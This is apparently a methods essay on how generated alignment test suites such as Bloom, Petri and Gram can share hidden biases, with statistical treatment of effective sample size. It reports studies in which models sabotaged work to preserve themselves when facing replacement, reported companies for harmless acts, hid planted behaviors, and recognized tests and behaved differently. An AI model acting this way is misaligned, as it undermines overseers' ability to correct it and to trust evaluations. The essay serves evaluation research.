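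A fixed test loses value once its questions appear in the training data for new models. Bloom can also write new scenarios from the same seed, and researchers can make them harder as models improve. This protection is incomplete, because published Bloom scenarios could enter training data too, and models could learn to recognize their style.

Speed also makes it practical to change one factor at a time, which is valuable on Schupbach's account of varied evidence. Anthropic used Petri to study whistleblowing by models that discover wrongdoing in a fictional company, comparing the original scenario with versions that removed a single element. Models tried to report the wrongdoing less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Yet some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless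 acts, such as putting sugar in candy. This is evidence against the explanation that they were simply trying to prevent harm, and a suite made up entirely of serious crimes could not have produced it.

But a generator that improvises a conversation doesn't hold everything else constant. Gupta and colleagues caution that Bloom cannot guarantee that two test cases differ by exactly one word, except in single-message tests with fixed text. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) handles this differently. It built on Petri to test whether the company's Gemini models would sabotage the work they were given, and used only 17 scenarios, all about sabotage by coding and research agents. In some, sabotage would help a model protect itself or gain power, and in others it would help complete a legitimate task in a way the user had not intended.

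Gram also varies the auditing agent's attitude, which would otherwise be the same in every conversation. An "observe" agent simulates the situation and watches, while a "red team" agent tries to elicit misbehavior, as Petri's agents do by default. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post that accompanied the work, the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, and in up to 8% with the red-team agent. A suite that used only one type of agent would not have revealed this difference, however many scenarios it included.

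When a model misbehaves, Gram can pass the transcript to an investigator, another AI agent, which builds a fixed copy of the scenario and adjusts it until the misbehavior recurs reliably. The investigator then proposes possible causes and removes them one at a time. In one scenario, Gemini models acted to preserve themselves while summarizing a budget that recommended replacing them. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) reduced the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

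This partly answers the objection that someone has to suspect a cause before a generator can test it, because the investigator thought of this one without help. But the investigator still started from a scenario people had designed and a behavior they had already noticed. The interpretation is also uncertain. The sentence may have invited the model to play a threatened AI, but a model that did want to survive would also have less reason to act once the threat was gone.

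### Tests on planted behaviors

Researchers can test a suite by planting a behavior in a model and seeing whether the suite detects it. They cannot check an elicitation rate directly, because nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters its users or hides its mistakes. Gupta and colleagues planted ten traits, including flattery, deference to users who are wrong, and a tendency to become more cheerful as a conversation goes on. For each trait, they compared a Claude model whose system prompt told it to show the trait with the same model without that prompt. Each suite had 50 conversations, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times. They hid the planted instruction from the judge and from the model that ran the conversations.

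Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten traits, even without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This is good evidence of sensitivity, meaning that the elicitation rate rises when the described behavior becomes more common. A pipeline that wrote irrelevant scenarios or scored them at random would have failed. But Gupta and colleagues used the same description to seed the suite and to instruct the altered model. If a description of deference mentions only factual errors, the altered model will defer on facts and the suite will test facts. Both will leave out deference to bad plans, and the suite will still pass the test. A model that follows an explicit instruction may also show a trait more plainly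 than one that acquired it in training.

The comparison also doesn't detect errors that affect both models equally. If a flawed rubric raised both elicitation rates by ten percentage points, the gap would stay the same and the suite would still pass. A suite can pass even if its scenarios aren't varied. Fifty versions of a single scenario could separate the two models just as well if that scenario elicited the trait.

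Variants are independent if they don't tend to be wrong together, and a difference between two averages cannot show whether they do. A better test would be to plant behaviors using descriptions that the suites' authors had never seen, then check whether suites from different sources missed the same behaviors.

Human scoring is a partial check on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts themselves, covering 12 behaviors, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 with the scores from Claude Opus 4.1, their preferred judge. This makes a gross scoring error less likely. But the scorers had also developed the judge's instructions, and they could only score situations the pipeline had produced.

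In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviors more deeply, through training. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviors. The four versions combined two ways of instilling the behavior, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. They then generated 50 scenarios per model to check that the training had worked, and all 56 models showed their behavior more than the original model did.

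This check has much the same weakness as Bloom's. The test scenarios came from a modified version of the pipeline that had generated the training conversations, so the models faced situations much like those they had learned from. This applies even to the models trained on documents, because the training against admissions included 1,000 conversations from that pipeline demonstrating the behavior. The test also covered only the kinds of situation in which the generator predicted the behavior would appear.

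AuditBench's main experiment was harder because the investigating agent did not know which behavior it was looking for. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with a model-based tool that wrote varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Generated variety can therefore help find behaviors that nobody has described in advance. The benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the target. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models.

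Access to Petri transcripts slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate, to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an early version of Petri with its standard seeds, which concentrated on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and did not match most of the planted behaviors. The transcripts helped the agent identify deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. For a planted concern with animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The crowdsourced projects prevented this kind of influence by keeping their teams from seeing one another's materials.

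## Checking for biases common to all of a generator's scenarios

A slant like the one in the Petri summaries is hard to notice within one suite because every scenario shares it. The basic check is to test the same hypothesis on the same target model with scenarios from a different source and see whether the result changes.

For a generated scenario, the design effect *u* from the earlier equation has two parts:

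*u* = *b* + *v*

Here *b* is the same for every scenario from one source, and *v* varies from scenario to scenario. Averaging over a thousand scenarios almost eliminates *v* but leaves *b* unchanged. The difference between two sources' averages is therefore an estimate of *b*₁ − *b*₂.

Suppose tests find concealment in 22% of one generator's 500 scenarios and 35% of another's 500. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so a 13-point gap must come from a difference between the generators. The comparison doesn't show which suite is wrong, or whether each is right about a different set of situations. Comparing rates can expose a bias, but equal rates wouldn't rule one out, because both generators might have the same bias.

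### Human and model authors on the same traits

The datasets of Perez and colleagues include 16 categories, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, for which both people and a language model wrote questions. In 2024, researchers gave these 24,500 multiple-choice questions, about a third of them human-written, to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The share of answers that matched the trait being tested differed between human-written and model-written questions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. It was largest for power-seeking, where Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

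The 88% figure may be wrong because the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories had inverted answer keys. If the inversion affected only the model-written questions and nobody corrected it before this comparison, the correct figure would be 12%, and the gap would be 13 points instead of 63. Either way, an inverted key is a good example of a shared error because it reverses the meaning of every answer.

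The questions also differed in form. The human-written ones all ended with "Answer:", while the model-written ones had irregular headings and occasionally revealed the expected choice. A simple classifier using only the questions' embeddings could separate the two sets with 99% accuracy, although the researchers had trouble telling individual questions apart by reading them. Their analysis suggested that the sets differed in formality, readability and subject matter. The gap in the target models' answers is the more important result, because two sets can be easy to separate and still measure the same trait.

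Some of the evidence favors the generators. An early version of Claude wrote the original questions, and when the researchers generated new ones with a current model, the gap shrank to 2–3 points. But it shrank only after they extracted the main topics from the human questions and told the model to write about them. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have come from the choice of situations to ask about. Because the new questions borrowed part of the human design, their agreement with the human questions is also weak evidence that either set is right.

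A judge model gave the human questions an average of 7.2 on a 10-point quality rubric, against 8.1 for the model-written ones. The judge came from a different company than the generator, which reduces the risk that it preferred its own style, but it might still have favored features common to text from language models in general. The researchers dropped the human topics from their final datasets because they didn't want to inherit the gaps in what people had thought to ask.

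### One pipeline with different generators

In a Bloom pipeline, researchers can replace the model that invents the scenarios without changing anything else. Gupta and colleagues asked four models to each write 100 questions for a political bias test, using the same definition of bias, and repeated this three times. Another model then classified the questions.

All four generators spread their questions fairly evenly over topics such as the economy and international relations, so a count of topics would not reveal how differently they asked. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote far more questions charged toward the Democratic side than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative charge, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. A target model that stays balanced on neutral questions but gives way to a user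 with strong views would therefore look better in GPT-5's suite than in Grok 4's.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) noticed something similar on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They sampled 150,000 pairs of values, such as following a task and serving a business, and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Different generators had distinct styles and favored different topics, so the researchers divided the work about equally among Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios. This is weaker evidence than Bloom's comparison because they didn't measure the size of the topical biases, but they had reason to look at many scenarios.

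Both projects also had gaps that changing the generator did not fill. None of the setups Gupta and colleagues tried produced many questions about culture, one of the three types they counted. In the larger project, safety measures blocked many requests for high-risk scenarios, so Zhang and colleagues had too few cases of real biological and chemical danger. Models from different companies decline to write about much the same dangers. In the notation above, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are then both large and nearly equal, so the basic check does not detect them.

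### Who conducts the conversation

The model that plays out a scenario can also bias a suite. Gupta and colleagues took three of their planted traits, had Claude Opus 4.1 write 50 scenarios for each, and had four models run the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts. One trait was a tendency to become more cheerful as a conversation goes on. For that trait, the altered and ordinary targets differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale when most of the models ran the conversations, but by about 1 point when GPT-5 did.

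The researchers had planted the trait, so we know which answer is closer to the truth. Someone who used only GPT-5 to test an unfamiliar model would have concluded that the trait was nearly absent. GPT-5 wasn't a worse choice in general, since Gupta and colleagues thought it was the best at simulating complex technical environments. They thought Claude Opus 4.1 was the best at drawing out behavior in conversation.

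The agent's instructions can have the same effect as the choice of agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a modified version of Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers instructed the auditing agent to try to find misalignment, and with ordinary research tasks it sometimes rewrote the task to make it objectionable. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to train models to solve students' homework for them, which the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers removed that instruction for the ordinary tasks. If they had kept it, they could have mistaken the refusals for a general reluctance to help with research.

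*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each role contributes. The researchers wanted to help organizations compare the safety of models in languages and sectors that have no established test. They used eight fixed scenarios on Norwegian safety and legal questions. The target models came in three sizes, each in a normal version and a version with its ability to refuse removed. The researchers combined these with auditing agents and judges of various sizes and ran each combination ten times.

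They reported partial *η*², which for each factor is

*η*² = *S*(factor) / (*S*(factor) + *S*(residual))

where *S* is the sum of squared differences in score that the factor accounts for, and the residual is whatever no factor explains. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditing agent and 0.25 for the judge. These values don't need to add up to 1, because each leaves out the other factors. Solving for *S* shows that the agent and judge together accounted for about two-thirds as much variation as the target did. That is a lot, given that half of the targets had lost their ability to refuse and should have been easy to tell apart from the rest.

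Judges mostly disagreed about the overall level of the scores, a difference that largely cancels when researchers compare two targets. The agents' effects did not cancel in the same way. When Gautam and colleagues added a stronger model as both agent and judge, scores fell for both safe and unsafe targets, and the differences between targets changed too. The agent's *η*² rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18. Comparing models therefore corrects well for a harsh or lenient judge but less well for a biased auditing agent. The experiment used the same eight scenarios throughout, so it did not measure how much the scenarios' author matters.

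A weak judge can still miss serious failures. The smallest one in the study gave a passing or nearly passing grade to 44% of the transcripts that the strongest judge had rated as serious failures. Souly and colleagues had the opposite problem, since every transcript that their judge flagged as sabotage and people then reviewed was a false alarm.

### Rankings under different settings

The models might rank in the same order across pipelines even if their absolute rates differ. In their self-preference tests on four Claude models, Gupta and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured the agreement among the resulting rankings with Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For *m* rankings, the average correlation between pairs is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), shown in the last column of this table.

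| Setting | Rankings compared | *W* | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts, from 0 to 4 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Maximum length of 1, 2, 5 or 10 turns | 4 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of the models running the test | 4 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the first two rankings as mostly robust. With only four models, however, a single consistent result can account for most of the agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias was consistently low. If that model had always ranked last and the order of the other three had been random, *W* would have averaged about 0.7. The figures of 0.66 and 0.63 are therefore good evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5's rank but almost none about the order of the other three.

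Claude Opus 4.1 also wrote and ran all of these tests. The values of *W* show how rankings respond to settings within one generator's suites, but they don't show whether the rankings would stay the same with a different generator.

### Targets from the generator's own family

Another problem is that a test may suit the target model in particular if the same model, or a closely related one, generated it. The clearest measurements of this effect come from tests of ability.

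In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build a translation test. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three models translated them, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations. The researchers defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), so a negative number means a model ranks better on its own test than it does on average on the other two.

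The table gives averages for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. In the first row, an independent scoring program replaced the model as judge.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

On average, each model ranked first when it acted as its own examiner. This bias appeared even though the prompt had asked for varied topics, lengths and styles.

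The bias arose partly because models that wrote a text together with a reference translation tended to produce texts they could translate well. It persisted when they wrote only the text. Even on different topics, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, and a model seems to handle its own writing habits better than other models do. In an extreme case, 22.3% of Gemini's texts in the languages studied most closely were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Models acting as judges may also recognize and favor their own style.

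Self-bias from the texts alone was smaller when Xu and colleagues kept the 50 texts least like a model's other texts instead of the 50 most like them. It went from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.21 to +0.05 for Claude Opus 4. The bias was also much weaker when models wrote in English, where all three models have a wide vocabulary. On open-ended English prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but still about −0.2 for GPT-4.1.

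Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared generated tests with established human-written ones. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, and defined self-bias as this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human test. Across seven generators, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. At that average, a model that matched the reference average on the human mathematics test would score about 10% above it on a test the model had written.

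To find the causes, the researchers changed one ingredient of the test at a time. To isolate style, they had each model reword human questions. To isolate the choice of subject, they had another model, o3-mini, reword and answer each model's own questions. To isolate the answer key, they used human questions with the model's own answers. The answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that makes a mistake in the key tends to make it again in the test. Subject matter contributed 18% and 11%, and style 15% and 9%.

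The human tests were an imperfect standard. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the generated tests, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to human test questions in those models' training data, which had inflated their scores on the human tests.

They also found that enlarging the suite did not reduce a shared error. When they pooled questions from several generators with equal weight, self-bias stayed at about 0.021 as they went from 50 to 100 to 200 questions per subtask. Going from three generators to seven, with the total number of questions fixed, reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008. Some of that reduction is dilution, since each model wrote a seventh of the questions instead of a third.

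### From ability to behavior

These numbers don't transfer directly to tests of behavior. The largest cause that Yuan and colleagues found was the answer key. A scenario about hidden mistakes has a rubric instead, which can fail in a similar way. If the target and the judge come from a family of models that learned in training to treat a vague apology as an adequate confession, the target will offer vague apologies and the judge will accept them. Every scenario will then make concealment look rarer than it is.

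The effect of subject matter probably carries over too. A generator may tend to write about kinds of misbehavior that its developer trained against, and a target from the same developer will have had the same training. Low self-bias in English isn't much reassurance, because generators with equally rich vocabularies can still choose different situations, as the political questions showed. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict than in a test of ability, since a familiar style could make a scenario either more convincing to the target or easier for it to recognize as artificial.

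Measuring the bias requires at least two model families, each used as both generator and target. Suppose the concealment rate in family A's suite is 15% for A and 25% for B, while in B's suite it is 24% for A and 18% for B. A's rate is 10 points lower than B's in A's suite and 6 points higher in B's suite, so the gap shifts by 16 points depending on which family wrote the scenarios. If one suite had raised both families' rates equally, the gap would have stayed the same.

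The evidence on judges is more encouraging. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering behaviors such as honesty and acceptance of correction, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Two Claude models scored highest, but the researchers found negligible bias in Claude's scoring of its own family. On 50 transcripts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of human raters.

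The humans and the judge agreed less about their reasons. Each scenario had a list of specific failures, and the overlap between those the judge marked and those most raters marked was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Petrova and Burden also found that models that scored well on one behavior tended to score well on most others, which they interpret as a general alignment factor. But the same judge scored all 37 behaviors, so if it favored a certain style of answer, that would produce some of the same pattern.

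The scenarios came from Bloom, Petri and human authors, and people reviewed everything a machine had written. The overall scores combine all three sources. The dataset is public and records each scenario's source, so other researchers could rank the 24 models separately by source. This would be a direct version of the basic check and would take little work.

### Signs that give a test away

A generator can also leave clues that a scenario is a test, and a target that recognizes them may behave better than usual. Souly and colleagues noticed that Petri's auditing agent sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned tool results that looked fake, and played users who didn't act like real ones.

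A model may become suspicious because of the task or the environment, meaning the users, tools and files. A strange task, such as an offer of unusual power, may be essential to what the researchers are testing. It need not make the test misleading, because if the task would look equally strange in real use, the model would have the same suspicions there.

To separate clues in the tasks from clues in the environment, the researchers collected records of their institute's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They had a model summarize each task, then ran the same tasks in a simulation that copied Claude Code's real instructions and tools. Because the tasks matched, any remaining clue that a transcript came from a test had to be in the environment. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the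 time. In the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri's transcript as the more test-like one 74% of the time. But every model still found the new sabotage transcripts more test-like than real use, so the tasks themselves probably contained clues.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the test environment more realistic with the revised seeds described earlier and a realism classifier, a model that reads each of the auditing agent's messages before the target does and requests a rewrite if one is implausible. It tested both on ten targets, with two auditing agents and three judges from different companies. Together, they reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models, measured by how often the target mentions being tested, by a median of 47.3%. The new seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. If the two worked independently, the combined drop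 would be 1 − 0.783 × 0.628, or about 51%, so they seem to remove largely different cues. These reductions are relative, so a model that had mentioned testing in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16%.

Rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar for most targets, which is some evidence that the artificial cues had not been hiding much misbehavior, at least in the models of that time. Several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some targets missed the opportunities for misbehavior, not because their values were better. The correction had introduced a new shared error by making those opportunities less conspicuous.

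A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so a drop in spontaneous mentions doesn't show that recognition has dropped. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

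High realism ratings from people don't rule out a bias shared by all of a generator's scenarios. Petrova and Burden had people with experience of AI rate 100 of their scenarios, and the average for realism was 4.10 out of 5. But people judge whether a situation could happen, while a model may react to regularities across generated text that human readers overlook.

A more direct method is to show a model an audit next to a real transcript and count how often it mistakes the audit for the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the model would do so half the time. In research published by Anthropic on audits for reward hacking, giving the auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the lack of realism was not driving this particular result, although the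 model could still identify the improved audits most of the time.

The effect can depend on the target model. In more recent experiments, researchers had the target criticize the auditing agent's drafts for realism before the conversation began. Mentions of testing fell by about half. Scores for concerning behavior rose slightly for two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that the more realistic scenarios made the Claude models more likely to give in to pressure from users, while the scenarios for GPT-5.5 became less harmful. If so, the artificial style of the earlier audits made some models look better than they were but not others, and comparing the models' scores would not have removed the bias.

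## Estimating how many independent designs a suite is worth

If all of a generator's scenarios may share a bias, researchers need to know how much less information the suite provides than its size suggests. Survey statisticians have a similar problem. Interviewing ten people in one village is cheaper than interviewing one person in each of ten villages, but neighbors tend to give similar answers. Statisticians therefore convert the number of interviews into an effective number, which is the number of unrelated people who would have provided as much information.

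### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose a suite yields *n* results, each with variance *σ*², and every pair of results has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

An average of *N* independent results would have a variance of *σ*²/*N*. The two variances are equal when

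*N* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This *N* is the effective number. It equals *n* if the results are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) and 1 if they always move together (*ρ* = 1), regardless of *n*. For correlations in between, *N* rises toward 1/*ρ* as *n* grows but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 results are worth about 9 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 10. This ceiling resembles the upper limit on the likelihood ratio for a suite that may be flawed, but it applies to averages.

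For generated scenarios, the correlation depends on the two quantities from the previous section: the bias *b* common to everything from one source, and the variation *v* between its scenarios. Let *B* be the variance of *b* across all the sources that could have written the suite, and *V* the variance of *v*, including chance variation in the target's answers. Two scenarios from the same source have the same *b* but different *v*, so

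*ρ* = *B* / (*B* + *V*) and 1/*ρ* = 1 + *V*/*B*

A low correlation can therefore mean that sources differ little, or just that single scenarios are very noisy.

### Scenarios and authors as samples

Statisticians call something a random effect if they treat it as a sample from a larger population, and a fixed effect if they want conclusions only about the cases they used. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating the words in their experiments as fixed effects. A difference between twenty nouns and twenty verbs could reappear with any number of new participants and still disappear with a different set of nouns and verbs. Clark argued that researchers should treat the words as a sample, as they already did the participants.

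The scenarios in a generated suite are a sample of what the generator could have written, and the generator is a sample of one from all the authors who could have written the suite. The usual standard error accounts only for the sampling of scenarios.

As an invented example, suppose concealment rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between generators, and results have a standard deviation of 50 points between scenarios from the same generator, which is typical of yes/no outcomes when both are about equally common. Then *B* is 100, *V* is 2,500, *ρ* is 100/2,600 or about 0.04, and the ceiling is 26. In the table, the apparent standard error is √(*V*/*n*), and the true one is √(*B* + *V*/*n*).

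| Scenarios from one generator | Apparent standard error (points) | True standard error (points) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 25.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |

However many scenarios one generator writes, they are worth at most 26 scenarios written by 26 different designers. Each of those 26 gives only a yes/no result, so together they still leave a standard error of 10 points. If we count whole suites instead of scenarios, everything from one generator counts as one design.

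With five generators writing 200 scenarios each, the standard error falls to √(100/5 + 2,500/1,000), or about 4.7 points. This assumes the five generators' biases are independent. Any bias they all share would remain in the average and would not be included in the standard error.

The real value of *B* matters a great deal, but there is little evidence on it. In the 2024 comparison of human-written and model-written questions, results from the two sources differed by an average of 14 points for one target model and 23 for the other. If we treat the two sources as random draws from a normally distributed population of authors, those gaps imply standard deviations of about 12 and 20 points. If we also keep the invented 50 points between scenarios, the ceilings would be about 17 and 7. The inverted answer keys may have inflated the larger gap. When the model wrote about topics taken from the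 human questions, the gap shrank to 2–3 points, which would put the ceiling in the hundreds. So a generator's scenarios could be nearly as good as independent ones if its bias is small, but two sources are far too few to show whether it is.

Collecting more data from one generator also cannot show how far it is from other generators. Its bias is the same in both halves of a suite and in a fresh suite from the same seed, so comparing its own results with each other cannot reveal that distance.

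### Clustered standard errors

When a suite contains groups of related results, researchers can use clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the grouping from the data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends them for tests such as reading comprehension, where several questions refer to one passage. The calculation measures how far each result is from the overall average and adds up these deviations within each group to get a total, *D*. The standard error is

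SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum of *D*² over all groups)

If the results within a group are unrelated, their positive and negative deviations mostly cancel and *D* stays small. *D* grows when the results rise and fall together, because the deviations add up. Miller calls this a "sliding scale" between treating every question as independent and treating each group as a single observation.

This works well for the groups inside a Bloom suite. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations has ten scenarios with five versions each. If results from versions of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), each set of five would be worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent results, and the whole suite about 17. Clustering by scenario would account for the correlation even if nobody knew its size.

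Clustering standard errors by generator does not work if one generator wrote every scenario. There is then only one group, and its deviations from its own average add up to exactly zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

Even five generators are too few for the method to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. With 11 to 20, a test that should produce false positives 5% of the time produces them 8–12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that clustered intervals fail in small evaluations, and it favors Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual error bars in large samples.)

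Five generators provide some information about *B*. If their rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among generators in general would run from about 6 to 29 points, assuming a normal distribution. The interval around the pooled rate also has to be wider, because with five groups the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96. This makes the margin in the example about 13 points rather than 9.

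Clustered standard errors correct the error bar but don't estimate how much each source of variation contributes. Multilevel models do both, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) explains in comparing Miller's method with a multilevel one. But a multilevel model covers only the levels researchers put in it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes evaluation data as responses nested within items, items within tasks and tasks within broader domains, and criticizes researchers for rarely analyzing the data that way. Those levels don't include the author of the items. The paper also introduces software that stops collecting data once an estimate is precise enough. In the invented example, such a rule could stop at an apparent standard error of 1.6 points when the true one was 10.

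### What the 1,086 scores in Petri 2.0 contribute

Published suites often come with several counts. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran each target model on 181 seeds with two auditing agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which produced 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then each scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per target.

| Count | What it averages out | What remains |
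|---|---|---|
| 181 seeds | Most of the variation between situations and between runs | Assumptions common to the people who wrote and revised the seeds |
| 2 auditing agents | Half of the variance due to the choice of agent | Biases that both agents have |
| 3 judges | Two-thirds of the variance due to the choice of judge | Biases that all three judges have |

The seeds contribute most of the variety, but only some of the 181 are relevant to any one behavior, and the others mostly add low scores. Two agents are better than one, but they provide almost no information about how much agents vary in general. With two agents, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across agents runs from less than half to about 32 times the observed value. The judges add no new situations, because they score the same transcripts.

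Anthropic labels its error bars as 95% confidence intervals but doesn't explain how it computed them. One possible mistake is treating all 1,086 scores as independent, which the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called pseudoreplication. Each seed produces six scores. If every pair of these had a correlation of 0.6 (again invented), the variance of the average would be 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 times as large as it appeared. The scores would then be worth about 272 independent ones, and the error bars would be half as wide as they should be. With perfect correlation, they would be too narrow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. *GYROval* recommends averaging repeated measurements first, which here would mean computing the standard error from 181 seed averages.

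Even then, the interval would only show how much the average might change if the same people wrote another 181 seeds in the same way and used the same agents and judges. Calculating it would also mean treating the seeds as a random sample, although Anthropic's researchers chose them for their variety and promise. Comparisons between targets are more reliable, especially if researchers subtract one target's score from another's on each seed.

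Repeating the same audits improves precision only within that narrow question, and the improvement is easy to overstate. Gautam and colleagues ran each combination of models ten times in their tests of Norwegian safety scenarios. For normal targets, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points (out of 100) away from the ten-run average, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. They concluded that ten runs stabilize a score to within about a point. But the ten-run average included those same nine runs. That overlap alone would shrink the typical gap to one-ninth, and 8.3/9 is 0.9. A ten-run average would typically be about 2.8 points, a third of 8.3, away from the average of unlimited runs.

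The researchers kept their eight scenarios fixed because estimating the variation between sets of scenarios would have required many more sets and runs than their resources allowed. They acknowledge that too narrow a set would give precise evidence about an incomplete concept.

### How much judge models overlap

Several recent studies have measured how much evidence is lost when judge models make similar errors. Even one judge can illustrate the problem. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and had the same models score the answers out of 10. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.02 ± 0.15 when it scored its own answers and 5.99 ± 0.23 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them. Each 95% interval may predict well how that judge would score Qwen's answers to similar questions, but neither comes close to including the other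 judge's average. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score.

Narrow error bars can be a sign that the scenarios are uniform. In the same study, MindEval consisted of 50 simulated therapy sessions with different patients, all scored by the same criteria. Results varied far less between these scenarios than between MT-Bench questions, yet the judges still disagreed substantially. More scenarios of the same kind would have narrowed the error bars without resolving the disagreement.

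For the safety benchmark AILuminate, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings to overall differences between judges and another 16.7% to judges' differing reactions to particular items.

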